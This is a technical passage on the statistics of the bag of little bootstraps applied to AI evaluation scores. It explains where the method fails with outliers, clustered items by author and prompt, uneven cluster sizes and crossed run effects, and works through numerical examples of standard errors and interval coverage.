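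Barrientos and Peña (2020), in *Bayesian Bootstraps for Massive Data*, expect the same trade-off for Bayesian versions of the two methods, which replace the whole-number counts with continuous random weights. They argue that the double version can perform better when there isn't enough time to process all n/b blocks of the data. They also note that estimators built from averages, including least-squares regression, don't need the approximation. For these, one can draw random weights for the items in each block, compute a few weighted totals, and add the totals across blocks to get exactly the Bayesian bootstrap result for the full dataset. This requires processing every block, so it can be much slower than either method.

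### Where the guarantees stop

Kleiner and colleagues don't expect BLB to work where the ordinary bootstrap fails. Two older methods, subsampling and the m-out-of-n bootstrap, do work in some of those cases.

The largest score in a dataset is a simple example. An evaluation might report the longest task a model completed, or the most harmful answer it gave. In an ordinary bootstrap, about 63% of the resamples include the top item and have the same maximum, so they poorly imitate how the maximum would vary over new datasets. BLB does even worse because practically every resample includes its subset's top item, which makes the reported standard error zero.

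The consistency theorem doesn't cover the leaderboard ranks of equally good models. Ratings vary smoothly with the data, but a rank jumps when two models trade places, and a tiny change in the data is enough to swap two equally good models. An interval for the difference between their ratings is safer than one for their ranks.

Scores with no fixed limits, such as completion times, costs and amounts of money earned, can cause further difficulties. When scores are right or wrong, or are rubric grades between 0 and 1, no single item can move an average of a million of them by more than one millionth. The consistency results for an average require scores with finite variance, and Ma and colleagues' error formula also requires finite higher moments. Kleiner and colleagues found this kind of difficulty in one simulated regression with very heavy tails, where neither BLB nor the ordinary bootstrap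 came close to the right interval width.

Basiri, Ollila and Koivunen (2015), in *Robust, scalable and fast bootstrap method for analyzing large scale data*, prove that when BLB uses least-squares regression, a single outlier in one subset can shift its estimated percentiles arbitrarily far. As with the maximum, practically every resample from that subset contains the outlier, which distorts the estimate. Averaging over subsets then carries the error into the final result.

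Suppose the million items are task completion times with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and a logging error turns one of them into 100,000 minutes. The standard error of the average time is 0.01 minutes without the error, and the usual formula gives 0.10 with it. Ten disjoint subsets miss the bad record 96% of the time, and BLB then gives 0.01. In the other 4% of cases, the affected subset gives about 1.6, and the average over the ten is 0.17. BLB with a few subsets therefore either misses the outlier or overstates its effect, and a user who ran it once would not know which.

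Much of the problem comes from using the average as the estimator, since the formula's result is also ten times too large once the bad record is in the data. Basiri and colleagues instead use a robust regression that gives extreme points little or no weight, with a shortcut to avoid refitting it on every resample. In one of their settings, with 50,000 data points and 50 input variables, the resulting intervals can tolerate outliers in up to 47.5% of a subset. Taking the median over subsets instead of the average would also hide the effect of a single spoiled subset. But it would also hide a subset whose extreme value is real, and a few real extremes may account for much of the uncertainty in costs or completion times.

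## Clustered items: what the theory says

The million answers in the example come from 500 authors who each wrote 40 prompts with 50 items each, so the guarantees for independent items don't apply. The error in the resulting interval depends on how strongly scores in the same group are correlated. For an average, we can calculate the error exactly.

### The design effect

Suppose n items form equal clusters of size m and every score has variance σ². Two scores in the same cluster have correlation ρ, the intra-cluster correlation, and scores in different clusters are uncorrelated. The variance of the total of all n scores is the sum of their n variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. Each item has m − 1 partners in its cluster, and each of these pairs has covariance ρσ², so

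variance of the total = nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ².

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. It multiplies the variance, so its square root multiplies the standard error. The design effect is 1 when ρ = 0 and m when ρ = 1, where each cluster provides only as much information as a single item.

Suppose any two items on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.10. This is weak: if the model gets one item right, its chance of getting another item on that prompt right rises only from 70% to 73%. But each item shares its prompt with 49 others, so the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.10 = 5.9, and the standard error is 0.11 percentage points instead of 0.046.

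Items from different prompts by the same author may also be correlated. If that correlation is 0.02, one right answer raises the chance of another from 70% to 70.6%, a change too small to notice by reading transcripts. But each item is correlated with 1,950 others in this way, which adds 1,950 × 0.02 = 39 to the design effect. The design effect becomes 44.9 and the standard error 0.31 points. The correct 95% interval runs from 69.4% to 70.6%, and the million items carry about as much information as 22,000 independent ones. An interval that treats the items as independent would contain the true score in about 58% of repeated draws if items were correlated only within prompts, and in about 23% with the author effect included.

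(Both correlations are invented. On real evaluations, Miller found clustered standard errors up to three times as large as the ordinary ones.)

Differences between authors account for 40 of the 44.9 (2,000 × 0.02), differences between an author's prompts for 4 (50 × 0.08), and the items for 0.9. More items from the same authors therefore reduce the standard error very little. If every author wrote 80 prompts instead of 40, the evaluation would have two million items and its standard error would fall from 0.31 to 0.30 points. Hiring another 500 authors for the second million would reduce it to 0.22.

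### A clustered standard error in one pass

In practice, nobody has to know ρ or have clusters of equal size. For each cluster c, add up how far its scores are from the overall average:

R_c = (sum of the scores in cluster c) − (number of items in cluster c) × (overall average).

The clustered standard error is then

√(R₁² + R₂² + … + R_G²) / n,

where G is the number of clusters. Miller writes the same quantity as a sum over pairs of items and derives it from a regression that contains only an intercept. Squaring R_c multiplies every deviation in the cluster by every other one. The products of a deviation with itself add up to the ordinary formula for independent items, and the remaining products pick up whatever correlation the cluster contains. The formula also works for the difference between two models that answered the same items, with differences in place of scores.

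An author with 2,000 items of average difficulty would have an expected 1,400 right answers. If items were independent, the actual number would typically differ from that by about 20. With the correlations above, it would differ by about 137, or 6.9 percentage points. Squaring that deviation and summing over 500 such authors gives about 9.4 million, whose square root is 3,071. Dividing by the million items gives 0.31 percentage points.

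The formula needs enough clusters, and they must be independent of one another. With 500 authors, it averages 500 squared numbers, and the resulting standard error is typically off by about 3%. The formula for independent items was off by 0.04%.

### Why item-level BLB misses the clusters

The version of BLB described so far, which we call item-level BLB, draws and weights single items. Each of its n draws picks a correctly answered item with probability pⱼ, the subset's share of correct answers, regardless of who wrote the items. The variance of the weighted score is therefore pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/n, the same as for independent items.

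Raising r, the number of resamples, only measures each subset's bootstrap variance more precisely. Raising s, the number of subsets, brings the average of these variances closer to (1 − 1/b) times p(1 − p)/n, where b is the subset size and p = 0.70. Raising b removes the factor 1 − 1/b. All three changes lead to the same standard error of 0.046 points, as does setting b = n, which turns the method into an ordinary item-level bootstrap. The true variance is 5.9 or 44.9 times as large, and no choice of r, s or b corrects the underestimate.

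A user would see no sign of the problem in a subset. With b = n^0.7, a subset contains 15,849 items drawn from 20,000 prompts, or 0.8 items per prompt on average, against 50 in the full dataset. Each item in the subset shares its prompt with an average of 0.78 other items instead of 49. If only clustering by prompt matters, the design effect for the subset's own average is then 1.08 instead of 5.9. A user who suspected a problem might apply the clustered formula to the subset and rescale the result to a million items. This would give 0.048 points, and the user might well conclude that clustering was harmless. Comparing subsets doesn't help either, because they are all random selections from the same million items by the same 500 authors, so their scores vary just as they would for independent items. Miller therefore advises drawing whole clusters when estimating variances from a subsample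 of questions.

Kleiner and colleagues demonstrated the failure themselves on a time series of 5,000 observations. Each observation was the sum of five consecutive random numbers, so neighbouring observations shared up to four of them. This dependence makes the variance of the average about five times what it would be for independent data. The true standard deviation of the average, multiplied by √n, was about 5. The ordinary bootstrap gave 2.2, and so did standard BLB for every subset size from n^0.6 to n^0.9. This is close to √5 (2.24), the correct value for independent data.

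Kleiner and colleagues then changed both sampling steps. They took each subset as an unbroken stretch of the series and built each resample by joining shorter runs from that stretch. The estimates rose to between 4.2 and 4.6, which is still somewhat low. They present the experiment only as a proof of concept. Evaluation items usually have no such order, but clustered items require changes to the same two steps.

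### Drawing whole clusters

A version of BLB for clusters already exists. Zhou, Zhou and Zhou (2021), in *Bag of little bootstraps for massive and distributed longitudinal data*, developed it for medical records, where one patient's repeated measurements form a cluster. In an evaluation with G clusters, it works like this:

1. Draw g of the G clusters at random, without replacement, and keep all their items.
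2. Draw G times with replacement from these g clusters, and record how often each one came up. The counts follow a multinomial distribution with G trials and g equally likely cells.
3. Compute the estimate, giving every item the count of its cluster as its weight.
4. Continue as in ordinary BLB, with r resamples per subset and s subsets.

With authors as clusters and g = 77, each resample consists of 500 draws from the 77 authors in the subset. The authors' average scores have a standard deviation of about 6.9 points, so the average of 500 draws has a standard deviation of 6.9/√500 = 0.31 points, which is the correct value.

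Clusters of unequal size need a little more care. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, which applies the cluster bootstrap to repeated diagnostic tests, keeps every observation from each subject it draws, so the number of observations varies from one resample to the next. An average score therefore has to be a ratio. If author c has M_c items, T_c of them right, and came up w_c times, the weighted score is

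(sum of w_c × T_c) / (sum of w_c × M_c).

As with the Poisson weights, dividing by the fixed n would inflate the standard error. Suppose the 500 authors wrote an average of 2,000 items each, with a standard deviation of 1,000, and the model answered exactly 70% of each author's items correctly. The ratio is 70% in every resample, so its standard error is zero, whereas dividing by n would give 1.6 points.

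The consistency theorem carries over because a data point can be an author's complete set of items and scores. The theorem then holds with G in place of n and g in place of b, as long as authors are independent draws from one population, the estimator changes smoothly with the distribution of authors, and authors' totals have finite variance. A ratio of two averages is smooth in this sense. Items by the same author can depend on each other in any way.

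Zhou, Zhou and Zhou argue in essentially this way for estimators fitted by maximum likelihood and by generalized estimating equations, a common regression method for repeated measurements. They say the faster convergence rates follow by similar arguments. Yao, Lee and Jin (2026), in *A Repeated Block Perturbation Subsampling for Large-Scale Longitudinal Data*, are more cautious and call the theory of such extensions to dependent data "generally nontrivial". That is fair for time series, where no two stretches are fully independent. For independent clusters, the original proof seems to need only one change, which is to treat clusters instead of items as the units.

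The change of units weakens the guarantee, though, because the error is now of order 1/G instead of 1/n, which here means 1/500 instead of 1/1,000,000. The authors must also come from one population, which limits how the user can form subsets. Zhou, Zhou and Zhou point out that treating each hospital's records as a subset works only if patients at all the hospitals are draws from the same population. If one contractor's authors are stored on one machine and another's on a second, each subset should include authors from both.

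Yao and colleagues propose an alternative that avoids the G draws. Their method includes each cluster with probability q and gives the included clusters random weights that average 1/q. The spread of the resulting estimates is larger than the standard error by a factor that can be calculated from q and the distribution of the weights, so the user divides the spread by that factor. With q = 77/500 and the gamma-distributed weights they recommend as a starting point, the factor would be about 2.5. They find that 50 to 200 repetitions are typically enough.

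### Two mistakes in the weights

A programmer can easily get the first step right and the second wrong by keeping whole clusters in the subset and then running the usual BLB code, which draws n single items from them. These draws are independent again, so the variance of the weighted score is pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/n and the standard error goes back to 0.046 points.

The other mistake is to draw whole clusters n times instead of G times. With prompts as clusters, this simulates an evaluation with a million prompts instead of 20,000, so the standard error comes out at 0.016 points, too small by a factor of √50, or about 7. This is worse than ignoring the clusters. The mistake is easy to make because Zhou, Zhou and Zhou write N for the number of clusters, while most descriptions of BLB use n for the number of data points.

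The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, that each scheme would produce on average with reasonably large subsets. In the third column, only items on the same prompt are correlated, and the true standard error is 0.11. In the fourth column, different prompts by the same author are also correlated, and the true standard error is 0.31.

| Unit drawn in each resample | Number of draws | Prompts matter | Prompts and authors matter |
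|---|---|---|---|
| Single items, even from whole clusters | 1,000,000 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Whole prompts | 1,000,000 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Whole prompts | 20,000 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Whole authors | 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Whole authors | 500 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

Resampling items in addition to clusters is a milder error. *A Proportional Random Effect Block Bootstrap for General Clustered Data* (2025) describes this as an optional second stage of the cluster bootstrap. A prompt's average already contains the noise from its 50 items, so resampling those items counts that noise twice. In the example where only prompts matter, this would make the standard error about 7% too large. When the clusters are whole authors, it would be only about 1% too large, because an average over 2,000 items contains little item noise.

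### Why the author is the right cluster

Only the last row of the table is correct in both columns. Drawing whole prompts treats two prompts by the same author as unrelated. If they are related, the standard error comes out at 0.11 points instead of 0.31, and the interval contains the true score only about 52% of the time. Drawing whole authors keeps each author's prompts together, which preserves any correlation within or between those prompts.

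When factors are nested, the cluster should therefore be the highest level that a new draw of the data would replace. If authors turn out to make no difference, clustering by author does little harm. The standard error is still right on average, but its typical error is about 3% instead of the 0.5% that 20,000 prompts would allow.

The sampling unit depends on what a new draw would replace. If the same 500 people will write every future version of the evaluation, and the score is meant to describe only their prompts, then differences between authors aren't sampling error. The unit is then the prompt, drawn separately within each author, and the standard error is about 0.10 points. But authors may not be the top level. If ten contractors hired the 500 authors and gave them different instructions, a claim about evaluations written by other contractors rests on ten clusters. Model runs don't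 fit into this hierarchy, because each run covers every prompt.

### When there are few clusters

Cluster-level BLB needs a subset size counted in clusters. The rule b = n^0.7 gives 15,849 items, the items of only about eight authors. If clusters are equal in size, a subset of g clusters gives a variance estimate that is on average 1 − 1/g times the right value, so eight authors would make it 12.5% too low. The 3,981-item subsets from the earlier example would hold two authors each and make it 50% too low.

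Applying the rule to authors gives g = 500^0.7, or about 77. The variance estimate is then only 1.3% too low. But 77 authors wrote 154,000 items, so each subset contains about 15% of the data and BLB saves much less work than it does for independent items.

Its accuracy is still good enough. We can replace n by G and b by g in the error formula that Ma and colleagues derived for averages. If the authors' averages are roughly normal, ten subsets with 100 resamples each give a standard error that is typically off by between 4% and 5%, compared with 3% for the clustered formula. Most of this error comes from having only 500 authors, so more resamples would help less than they did for independent items. A 95% interval around the full-data score would have coverage just under 95%.

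With 20 authors, the same rule would give subsets of eight, and even the clustered formula would typically be off by about 16%. Splitting so few clusters is unnecessary. For an average score, each author can be reduced to two numbers, how many items they wrote and how many of those the model answered correctly, and an ordinary cluster bootstrap on 20 or even 500 such pairs takes almost no time.

Rare categories can call for larger subsets. Zhou, Zhou and Zhou analysed 67,063 blood-sugar measurements from 10,195 diabetes patients and used 1,600 patients per subset, which is about G^0.8. They chose this size because smaller subsets would have had too few observations in some race categories. An evaluation that reports a separate effect for a rare language would have the same problem. Most of the study's BLB intervals for regression coefficients were close to those from the ordinary bootstrap.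 But BLB's interval for the residual variance was about twice as wide, and we can't tell which was better because the true value is unknown.

Yao and colleagues prove their results for the case where the number of clusters grows and their size stays limited. They warn that the guarantees may not extend to a small number of clusters with many observations each. An evaluation with 500 authors and 2,000 items per author falls between these two cases.

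### When a few clusters are very large

Suppose an automated template produced 800,000 of the million items and 499 people wrote the rest. The model gets 76% right on the template's items and 70% on the others, so its overall score is 74.8%. If the template is no more typical of the wider population than any one of those people, the true score is close to 70%. The clustered formula gives a standard error of about 1 point and an interval from about 73% to 77%, well above the true score.

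Cluster-level BLB would do even worse. About 85% of subsets with 77 clusters would not contain the template, so their standard errors would be those of an evaluation written entirely by people. The other 15% would consist almost entirely of the template's items, so their weighted scores would hardly vary. Either way, the standard error would be a few tenths of a point or less.

Chiang, Sasaki and Wang (2023), in *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data*, study a less extreme version of this problem. In the problem cases, cluster sizes are so uneven that the largest cluster contributes noticeably to the estimate's error however many clusters there are, even though its share of the items shrinks towards zero. They describe the unevenness with an index α between 1 and 2, where 2 is the ordinary case and lower values mean huge clusters are more common. Below 2, the variance of a cluster's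 total is infinite, which breaks one of the conditions for the consistency theorem. They prove that the estimate's error, divided by its clustered standard error, follows a normal distribution in large samples if and only if α = 2. In their examples, a test designed to reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time rejected it 8.7% of the time at α = 1.5 and 25% at α = 1.25.

They also show that the cluster bootstrap is inconsistent when α is below 2. Cluster-level BLB approximates that bootstrap, so it should fail here too.

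Such data may be common. Chiang and colleagues examined 31 articles with clustered standard errors in two leading economics journals, and a statistical test rejected α = 2 for 24 of them. They counted an article if the test rejected α = 2 for any of its regressions, so the share of affected results is probably smaller.

A simpler check from earlier theory is whether the square of the largest cluster's size is small compared with n. Chiang and colleagues note that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example with 500 equal authors, 2,000² divided by 1,000,000 is 4, so the condition fails, yet the clustered formula works well because no author stands out. The squared totals R_c² in the clustered formula are more informative. With 500 equal authors, each contributes 0.2% of the sum of these squared totals on average. If one author contributed a third of the sum, the interval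 would not be trustworthy.

Their remedy keeps the estimate and the clustered standard error but replaces the 1.96. An earlier version of the paper does this by subsampling:

1. Draw a small number of clusters without replacement, far fewer than G.
2. Compute the estimate from them, subtract the full-data estimate, and divide by the clustered standard error for those clusters alone.
3. Repeat this many times, and use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results in place of −1.96 and 1.96.

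The current version draws the small number of clusters with replacement and treats subsampling as a variant with similar theory. Both methods are valid for any α above 1 and up to 2, and the user doesn't need to know α. In a reanalysis of a study of political turnover and school test scores in 2,101 Brazilian municipalities, the p-value rose from 0.006 with conventional clustering to 0.266.

BLB also begins with a small group of clusters, but it then draws from them G times. With 77 authors and 500 draws, each author appears about 6.5 times per resample and is missing from only about one resample in 700. A huge cluster is therefore in almost every resample from its subset and in none from the other subsets. In repeated samples from the population, clusters of that size would appear in some samples and not in others. Subsampling imitates this because each small sample is itself a draw from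 the population, without the repetition. The G draws allow BLB to skip the rescaling that subsampling normally needs. Chiang and colleagues avoid rescaling by instead dividing each small-sample error by its own standard error, which cancels the unknown rate. The user still has to choose the size of the small samples, and Chiang and colleagues suggest the size at which slight changes to it affect the percentiles least.

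This method doesn't cover values of α below 1, where the average cluster size is infinite. An evaluation in which one template supplies 80% of the items looks more like that case. Capping cluster size can bias the score if large clusters are easier or harder than small ones.

The earlier version also proposes weighting each cluster by the inverse of its size. For an evaluation, this means computing each author's average score and then averaging those, so the template counts as one author among 500. In simulations with 50 clusters of extremely uneven sizes, this weighting cut the false rejection rate from 27% to 7%, against a target of 5%. In the template example, it would lower the reported score from 74.8% to about 70%. The new score estimates how the model does on a typical author's items, so the evaluation's makers would have to decide whether they want to report that.

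## Prompts, runs and authors at once: crossed dependence

Suppose the model answers all million items three times, and the reported score is the average over the three runs. Two answers can be correlated because the same person wrote the items or because they come from the same run. Authors aren't nested within runs, or runs within authors, so there is no highest level to use as the cluster. Merging all correlated answers would put everything in one cluster, because every run contains items by all 500 authors, and the variation between clusters can't be estimated from just one.

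### Three sources of variance

Take I prompts and R runs, and average each prompt's 50 items within a run. A prompt's score in a run is then the overall mean plus three deviations. The prompt effect is how much easier the prompt is than the average prompt, whatever the run. The run effect is how much better the run does than the average run, whatever the prompt. The interaction is everything else, including chance in the individual answers. If these have variances σ_P², σ_R² and σ_PR², the variance of the average score is

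σ_P²/I + σ_R²/R + σ_PR²/(IR).

*Uniform Inference for Two-Way Clustered Data* (Hounyo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for any complete grid whose rows and columns are independent draws from two populations. The row and column effects don't have to be additive, because the interaction term contains whatever they don't explain.

The run term doesn't contain I, so adding prompts or items doesn't change it. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, three runs give a standard error of 0.5/√3 = 0.29 points, however many items there are. Ten runs give 0.16, and reducing it to 0.05 would take 100 runs.

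With authors in place of prompts, the first and third terms together come to about 0.31 points, as calculated in the last section. The total standard error is therefore √(0.31² + 0.29²) = 0.42 points. Clustering by author gives only the 0.31, because a run effect shifts all authors' averages equally and doesn't change the differences between them. The resulting 95% interval would contain the true score about 85% of the time. Clustering by run misses the author effect instead, because all three runs use the same authors.

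More runs on fewer items can be a better use of the same budget. Suppose the evaluators keep all 20,000 prompts but only 5 of the 50 items on each, and do 30 runs instead of three. The model still gives three million answers, but the standard error falls from 0.42 to about 0.35 points. (This assumes that new runs are cheap, which isn't true if each one requires training a new model.)

### Why no bootstrap is exact

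One could resample prompts and runs at the same time, but McCullagh (2000), in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays*, proved that no scheme of this kind estimates the variance consistently in all cases. His argument starts from the unbiased estimate of the variance,

(MS_P + MS_R − MS_PR)/(IR).

Here MS_P is R times the sample variance of the prompt averages, and MS_R is I times the sample variance of the run averages. MS_PR is the sum of the squared remainders after removing both sets of averages, divided by (I − 1)(R − 1). We subtract MS_PR because the interaction makes both the prompt averages and the run averages vary, so the first two terms count it twice.

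The subtraction can make the estimate negative. Suppose there are two prompts with one item each, and the model gets the first right only in run 1 and the second right only in run 2. Every prompt average and every run average is 50%, so MS_P and MS_R are zero, MS_PR is 1, and the estimate is −0.25. A bootstrap variance can't be negative because it is an average of squares. McCullagh shows that every consistent estimate of the relevant kind must sometimes be negative, which rules out any resampling scheme whose draws don't depend on the scores. The formula is still usable for an average, and McCullagh gives a version that replaces negative components with zero.

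Drawing prompts and runs independently, each with replacement, gives a fairly accurate variance estimate. With I prompts and R runs, it multiplies the prompt term by 1 − 1/I on average, the run term by 1 − 1/R, and the interaction term by nearly 3 when I and R are both large. If there are no prompt or run effects, the estimated variance is therefore about three times the true variance. With three runs, the run term is too small, at two-thirds of its correct value.

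### Random weights for both factors

McCullagh's calculation assumes a complete grid. *The Pigeonhole Bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) extended it to large tables with many gaps, such as film ratings by viewer. *Bootstrapping Data Arrays of Arbitrary Order* (Owen and Eckles, 2012) then replaced the draws with random weights and allowed any number of factors. In each resample, every film and every viewer gets its own random weight with mean 1 and variance 1, and a rating's weight is the product of its film's weight and its viewer's weight.

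In a table with gaps, the variance depends on how often each film and each rater appears. Write N for the total number of scores and ν_A for the average number of scores, including the score itself, that share a given score's level of factor A. For factors A and B, the variance of the average is

(ν_A σ_A² + ν_B σ_B² + σ_AB²)/N.

In a complete grid of prompts and runs, each score shares its prompt with R scores and its run with I scores, which gives the earlier formula. In the Netflix data, with about 100 million ratings, ν is about 56,200 for films and 646 for raters. An ordinary bootstrap of single ratings in effect replaces both numbers with 1. If people like some films more than others, this bootstrap understates the variance due to films by a factor of 56,200, and its contribution to the standard error by a factor of about 237. In evaluations, ν can be even larger. Each of the three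 million answers shares its run with a million answers, so ν for runs is 1,000,000.

The product weights give approximately

((ν_A + 2)σ_A² + (ν_B + 2)σ_B² + 3σ_AB²)/N.

The 3 arises because each weight has a mean square of 2, so the product of two weights has a mean square of 4 and a variance of 3. With two factors, the estimate is therefore at most about three times the true value, and it gets that large only when the interaction is the sole source of variance. With three factors, the limit is about seven times. When the ν's are in the hundreds or more and the factors have real effects, the excess is negligible.

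This makes the method suitable for crossed factors with many levels, such as hundreds of human graders who each grade items by many authors, but not for three runs. Owen and Eckles assume that no single level accounts for much of the data, and they warn that their approximation gets less accurate when a factor has few levels. Their bound on the relative error of a main effect's term is about six times the largest level's share of the data. With three runs that share is one-third, so the bound is 200%. Owen and Eckles also find that weights of 0 or 2 with equal probability give the most stable results, but with three runs, all the run weights are zero in one resample out of eight, which leaves no data.

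### When even the right variance isn't enough

An interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors also requires the error in the score to be roughly normal, and with crossed factors it may not be. *Bootstrap with Cluster-Dependence in Two or More Dimensions* (Menzel, 2016) gives an example that translates easily to evaluations. Suppose each run has a tendency, such as giving short answers, that helps on some prompts and hurts on others. A prompt's score in a run deviates from the mean by the strength of the run's tendency times the prompt's sensitivity to it. If strength and sensitivity both average zero in their populations, there are no prompt effects or run effects, only interaction. The error in the score is then the product of their sample averages, which isn't normal even when both averages are.

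Now suppose the habit averages slightly more than zero, by an amount of order 1/√R. The error then has a different distribution, but R runs aren't enough to detect a shift that small. Menzel uses this to prove that no procedure, bootstrap or otherwise, is uniformly consistent under two-way clustering. A procedure may approach the right distribution for any one population as the data grow, but no amount of data guarantees that it is close for all populations at once.

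His own bootstrap splits the scores into row effects, column effects and remainders. It resamples the row and column effects after shrinking them, because the estimated effects also contain noise from the remainders, and it multiplies each remainder by random row and column weights. The shrinkage depends on the scores, so McCullagh's proof doesn't apply. Menzel offers three versions:

- One first checks whether row and column effects are present. It is consistent for any fixed population, but not uniformly.
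- One skips that check and is uniformly consistent as long as the error is normal in the limit.
- One is uniformly valid but conservative, and its intervals can be much too wide when the scores are in fact independent.

Subsampling is also consistent for any fixed population, although it approaches the right distribution more slowly.

Two papers from 2026 offer partial solutions. In *Bootstrap Inference under General Two-way Clustering*, Hounyo and Lin (2026) divide the possibilities into five cases and give a bootstrap that is uniformly valid in four of them, though one can't always tell from the data whether the fifth applies. Hounyo and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the estimator. They pair each run with a different prompt, so that no two selected scores share a run or a prompt, and average the results over several random pairings. Their intervals are uniformly valid, but with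 three runs each pairing uses only three scores. Like Menzel's, their theory requires many runs and many prompts.

Menzel's problem is probably minor for an ordinary accuracy score, because prompts differ greatly in difficulty and the prompt effects are much larger than the interaction. In Zhou and colleagues' data, models either passed all five attempts at a problem or failed all five about 80% of the time. The problem could matter more for the difference between two models on the same prompts, because much of the difficulty cancels. When Hounyo and colleagues simulated the pure product case, intervals based on the usual two-way standard error covered the true value only about 60% of the time.

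### What BLB can and cannot estimate

Cluster-level BLB over authors works as before if each author's answers from all the runs stay together. Every resample then averages over the same three runs, so the spread of the weighted scores includes the author and interaction terms but not the run term.

Taking subsets of runs is useless because it underestimates the run variance and saves almost no computation, since there are only a handful of run scores to compare. With three runs, the rule b = n^0.7 gives subsets of two, which on average yield half the correct run variance. With ten runs, it gives subsets of five, which yield 80%. A subset of one run yields zero variance.

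The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, that different schemes would produce on average in the example with three runs.

| What the scheme resamples | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Single answers | 0.03 |
| Whole runs | 0.24 |
| Whole authors, with the bootstrap or BLB | 0.31 |
| Authors and runs independently | 0.39 |
| Correct value | 0.42 |

If both factors have many levels, taking subsets of both at once inflates the interaction term more than the full bootstrap does. Suppose 500 graders each grade something by every one of the 500 authors, and each BLB subset contains 77 authors and 77 graders. McCullagh's calculation, extended to subsets, shows that BLB would multiply the interaction term by about 1 + 500/77 + 500/77 = 14, compared with 3 for the full bootstrap. This happens because an author's average in the subset comes from only 77 graders and is noisier than the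 average over all 500. Two separate BLB analyses, one over authors and one over graders, avoid this because adding their variances counts the interaction only twice.

### Adding a run term

The same addition works when there are only a few runs, but a direct calculation replaces the second BLB. The following steps come from the crossed variance formula, not from a published theorem. G is the number of authors.

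1. Run cluster-level BLB over authors, keeping all R runs together, and square the resulting standard error. Call this V_A. It estimates the author term plus the interaction term.
2. Compute the full score separately for each run. Take the sample variance of the R scores and divide it by R. Call this V_R. It estimates the run term plus the interaction term.
3. Use √(V_A + V_R) as the standard error, and put the interval around the score for the full data.
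4. Replace 1.96 with the 97.5th percentile of a t distribution with (V_A + V_R)²/(V_A²/(G − 1) + V_R²/(R − 1)) degrees of freedom. This is the standard Welch–Satterthwaite approximation.

Step 4 is needed because three runs give only a rough estimate of how much runs vary. If the true standard deviation between runs is 0.5 points and run effects are roughly normal, the estimate from three scores will be below 0.16 one time in ten and above 0.76 one time in ten. When V_A and V_R equal their true values of 0.094 and 0.083, the formula gives nine degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.26, so the interval is 69.0% to 71.0%. Over repeated draws, its coverage would be about 94%, compared with 93% for a multiplier of 1.96. The multiplier matters more when differences between runs cause most of the error. If they caused all of it, 1.96 would give 81% coverage with three runs, and the correct multiplier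 would be 4.30.

The sum counts the interaction term twice. If the interaction comes only from chance in individual answers, with the variance of 0.054 per answer used earlier, the double counting changes the standard error by less than 0.001 points. Some runs may also suit certain authors' items better than others. If that adds an author-by-run deviation of 2 points, the standard error is less than 1% too large. Subtracting MS_PR/(IR), computed with authors in place of prompts, removes the excess.

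The double counting can be larger than this. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, sampled five answers to each question in a multilingual reading test and added the variance between the five sets of answers to the bootstrap variance over questions. But the bootstrap variance for one set of answers already includes the randomness in the answers. For one model, the bootstrap standard deviation averaged 1.24 points across languages, and the combined figure was 1.47. If the answers to different questions were independent, 1.24 was already the right standard deviation for a single run's score.

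For an estimator such as a fitted rating, step 2 requires one full fit per run. If that takes too long, the analyst can fit every run on the same subset of authors, because the author effects still largely cancel in comparisons between runs.

### Which repeats need a run term

The V_R term is only for influences that affect a whole run. If a program asks the model each question three times, sampling independently each time, "run 2" is only a label for the second answer to each question, and there is no run effect. Zhou and colleagues' five runs were like this, since they sent the five attempts at each problem as separate requests in the same batch. The right procedure in this case is to average the answers to each item and then apply BLB to the averages, by cluster if the items have clusters. Adding V_R would count the noise in the answers twice. With three answers per item and otherwise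 independent items, this would make the standard error about 5% too large.

Zhou and colleagues note that cached responses or changes in the provider's service during the evaluation would violate independence. They couldn't check for gradual changes because they didn't know the order in which the provider processed their requests.

A rough check for a run-wide effect is to compare the spread of the run scores with the spread that independent answers would produce. On a million items, chance in the answers alone would give run scores a standard deviation of √(0.054/1,000,000), or 0.023 points, so an observed standard deviation of 0.5 points would be clear evidence of a run-wide effect. On 100 questions the same calculation gives 2.3 points, so the 3.1 points that *Jais 3* reported for a benchmark of that size could be mostly independent noise.

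A system prompt, the general instructions that precede every question, affects all the answers in a run. So does the random seed used in training, because it shapes the model that answers every item. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced a bootstrap that resamples both training seeds and test items to compare training procedures instead of individual trained models.

The runs must differ in whatever the interval is supposed to cover. In the designs that *How many prompts, models, and runs?* describes, repeated calls with the same instructions all share the effect of the wording, so averaging them doesn't reduce it. Three seeds with one system prompt therefore don't measure how the score would change with a different prompt. To include that variation, the evaluators need several system prompts they consider equally acceptable, and the number of prompts then replaces R.

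Some evaluation choices are fixed rather than sampled. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats the model, the temperature (which controls how random the answers are) and the scoring method as fixed, and recommends reporting how the score changes with them alongside the main estimate. An evaluator who tests two particular temperatures should report a score and an interval for each.

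A single run isn't enough to calculate V_R. BLB over authors then gives an interval for the score under that run's seed and settings, and any wider claim needs an estimate of the run variance from another source.

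## Simulations in which the true answer is known

Researchers who simulate data choose the population, so they can compare a method's answer with the true one. Most simulations of BLB use independent data and judge the intervals by their width or by how long they take to compute. Simulations with few clusters test other methods, including the cluster bootstrap. Cluster-level BLB approximates the cluster bootstrap, so those results apply to BLB too.

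### Interval widths with independent data

Kleiner and colleagues simulated datasets with n = 20,000 points and fitted either a linear regression with 100 coefficients or a logistic regression with 10. The input variables had a normal, a skewed or a heavy-tailed distribution. In half of the settings, the outcome also depended on the squares of the inputs, which the fitted model omitted. For each setting, they fitted the model to 2,000 datasets to find the true width of a 95% interval for each coefficient. They then ran BLB, the ordinary bootstrap, the m-out-of-n bootstrap and subsampling on five new datasets and recorded the relative error in the interval widths. BLB used r = 100 resamples per subset, and the subset size b ranged from n^0.5 (141 points) to n^0.9 (about 7,400).

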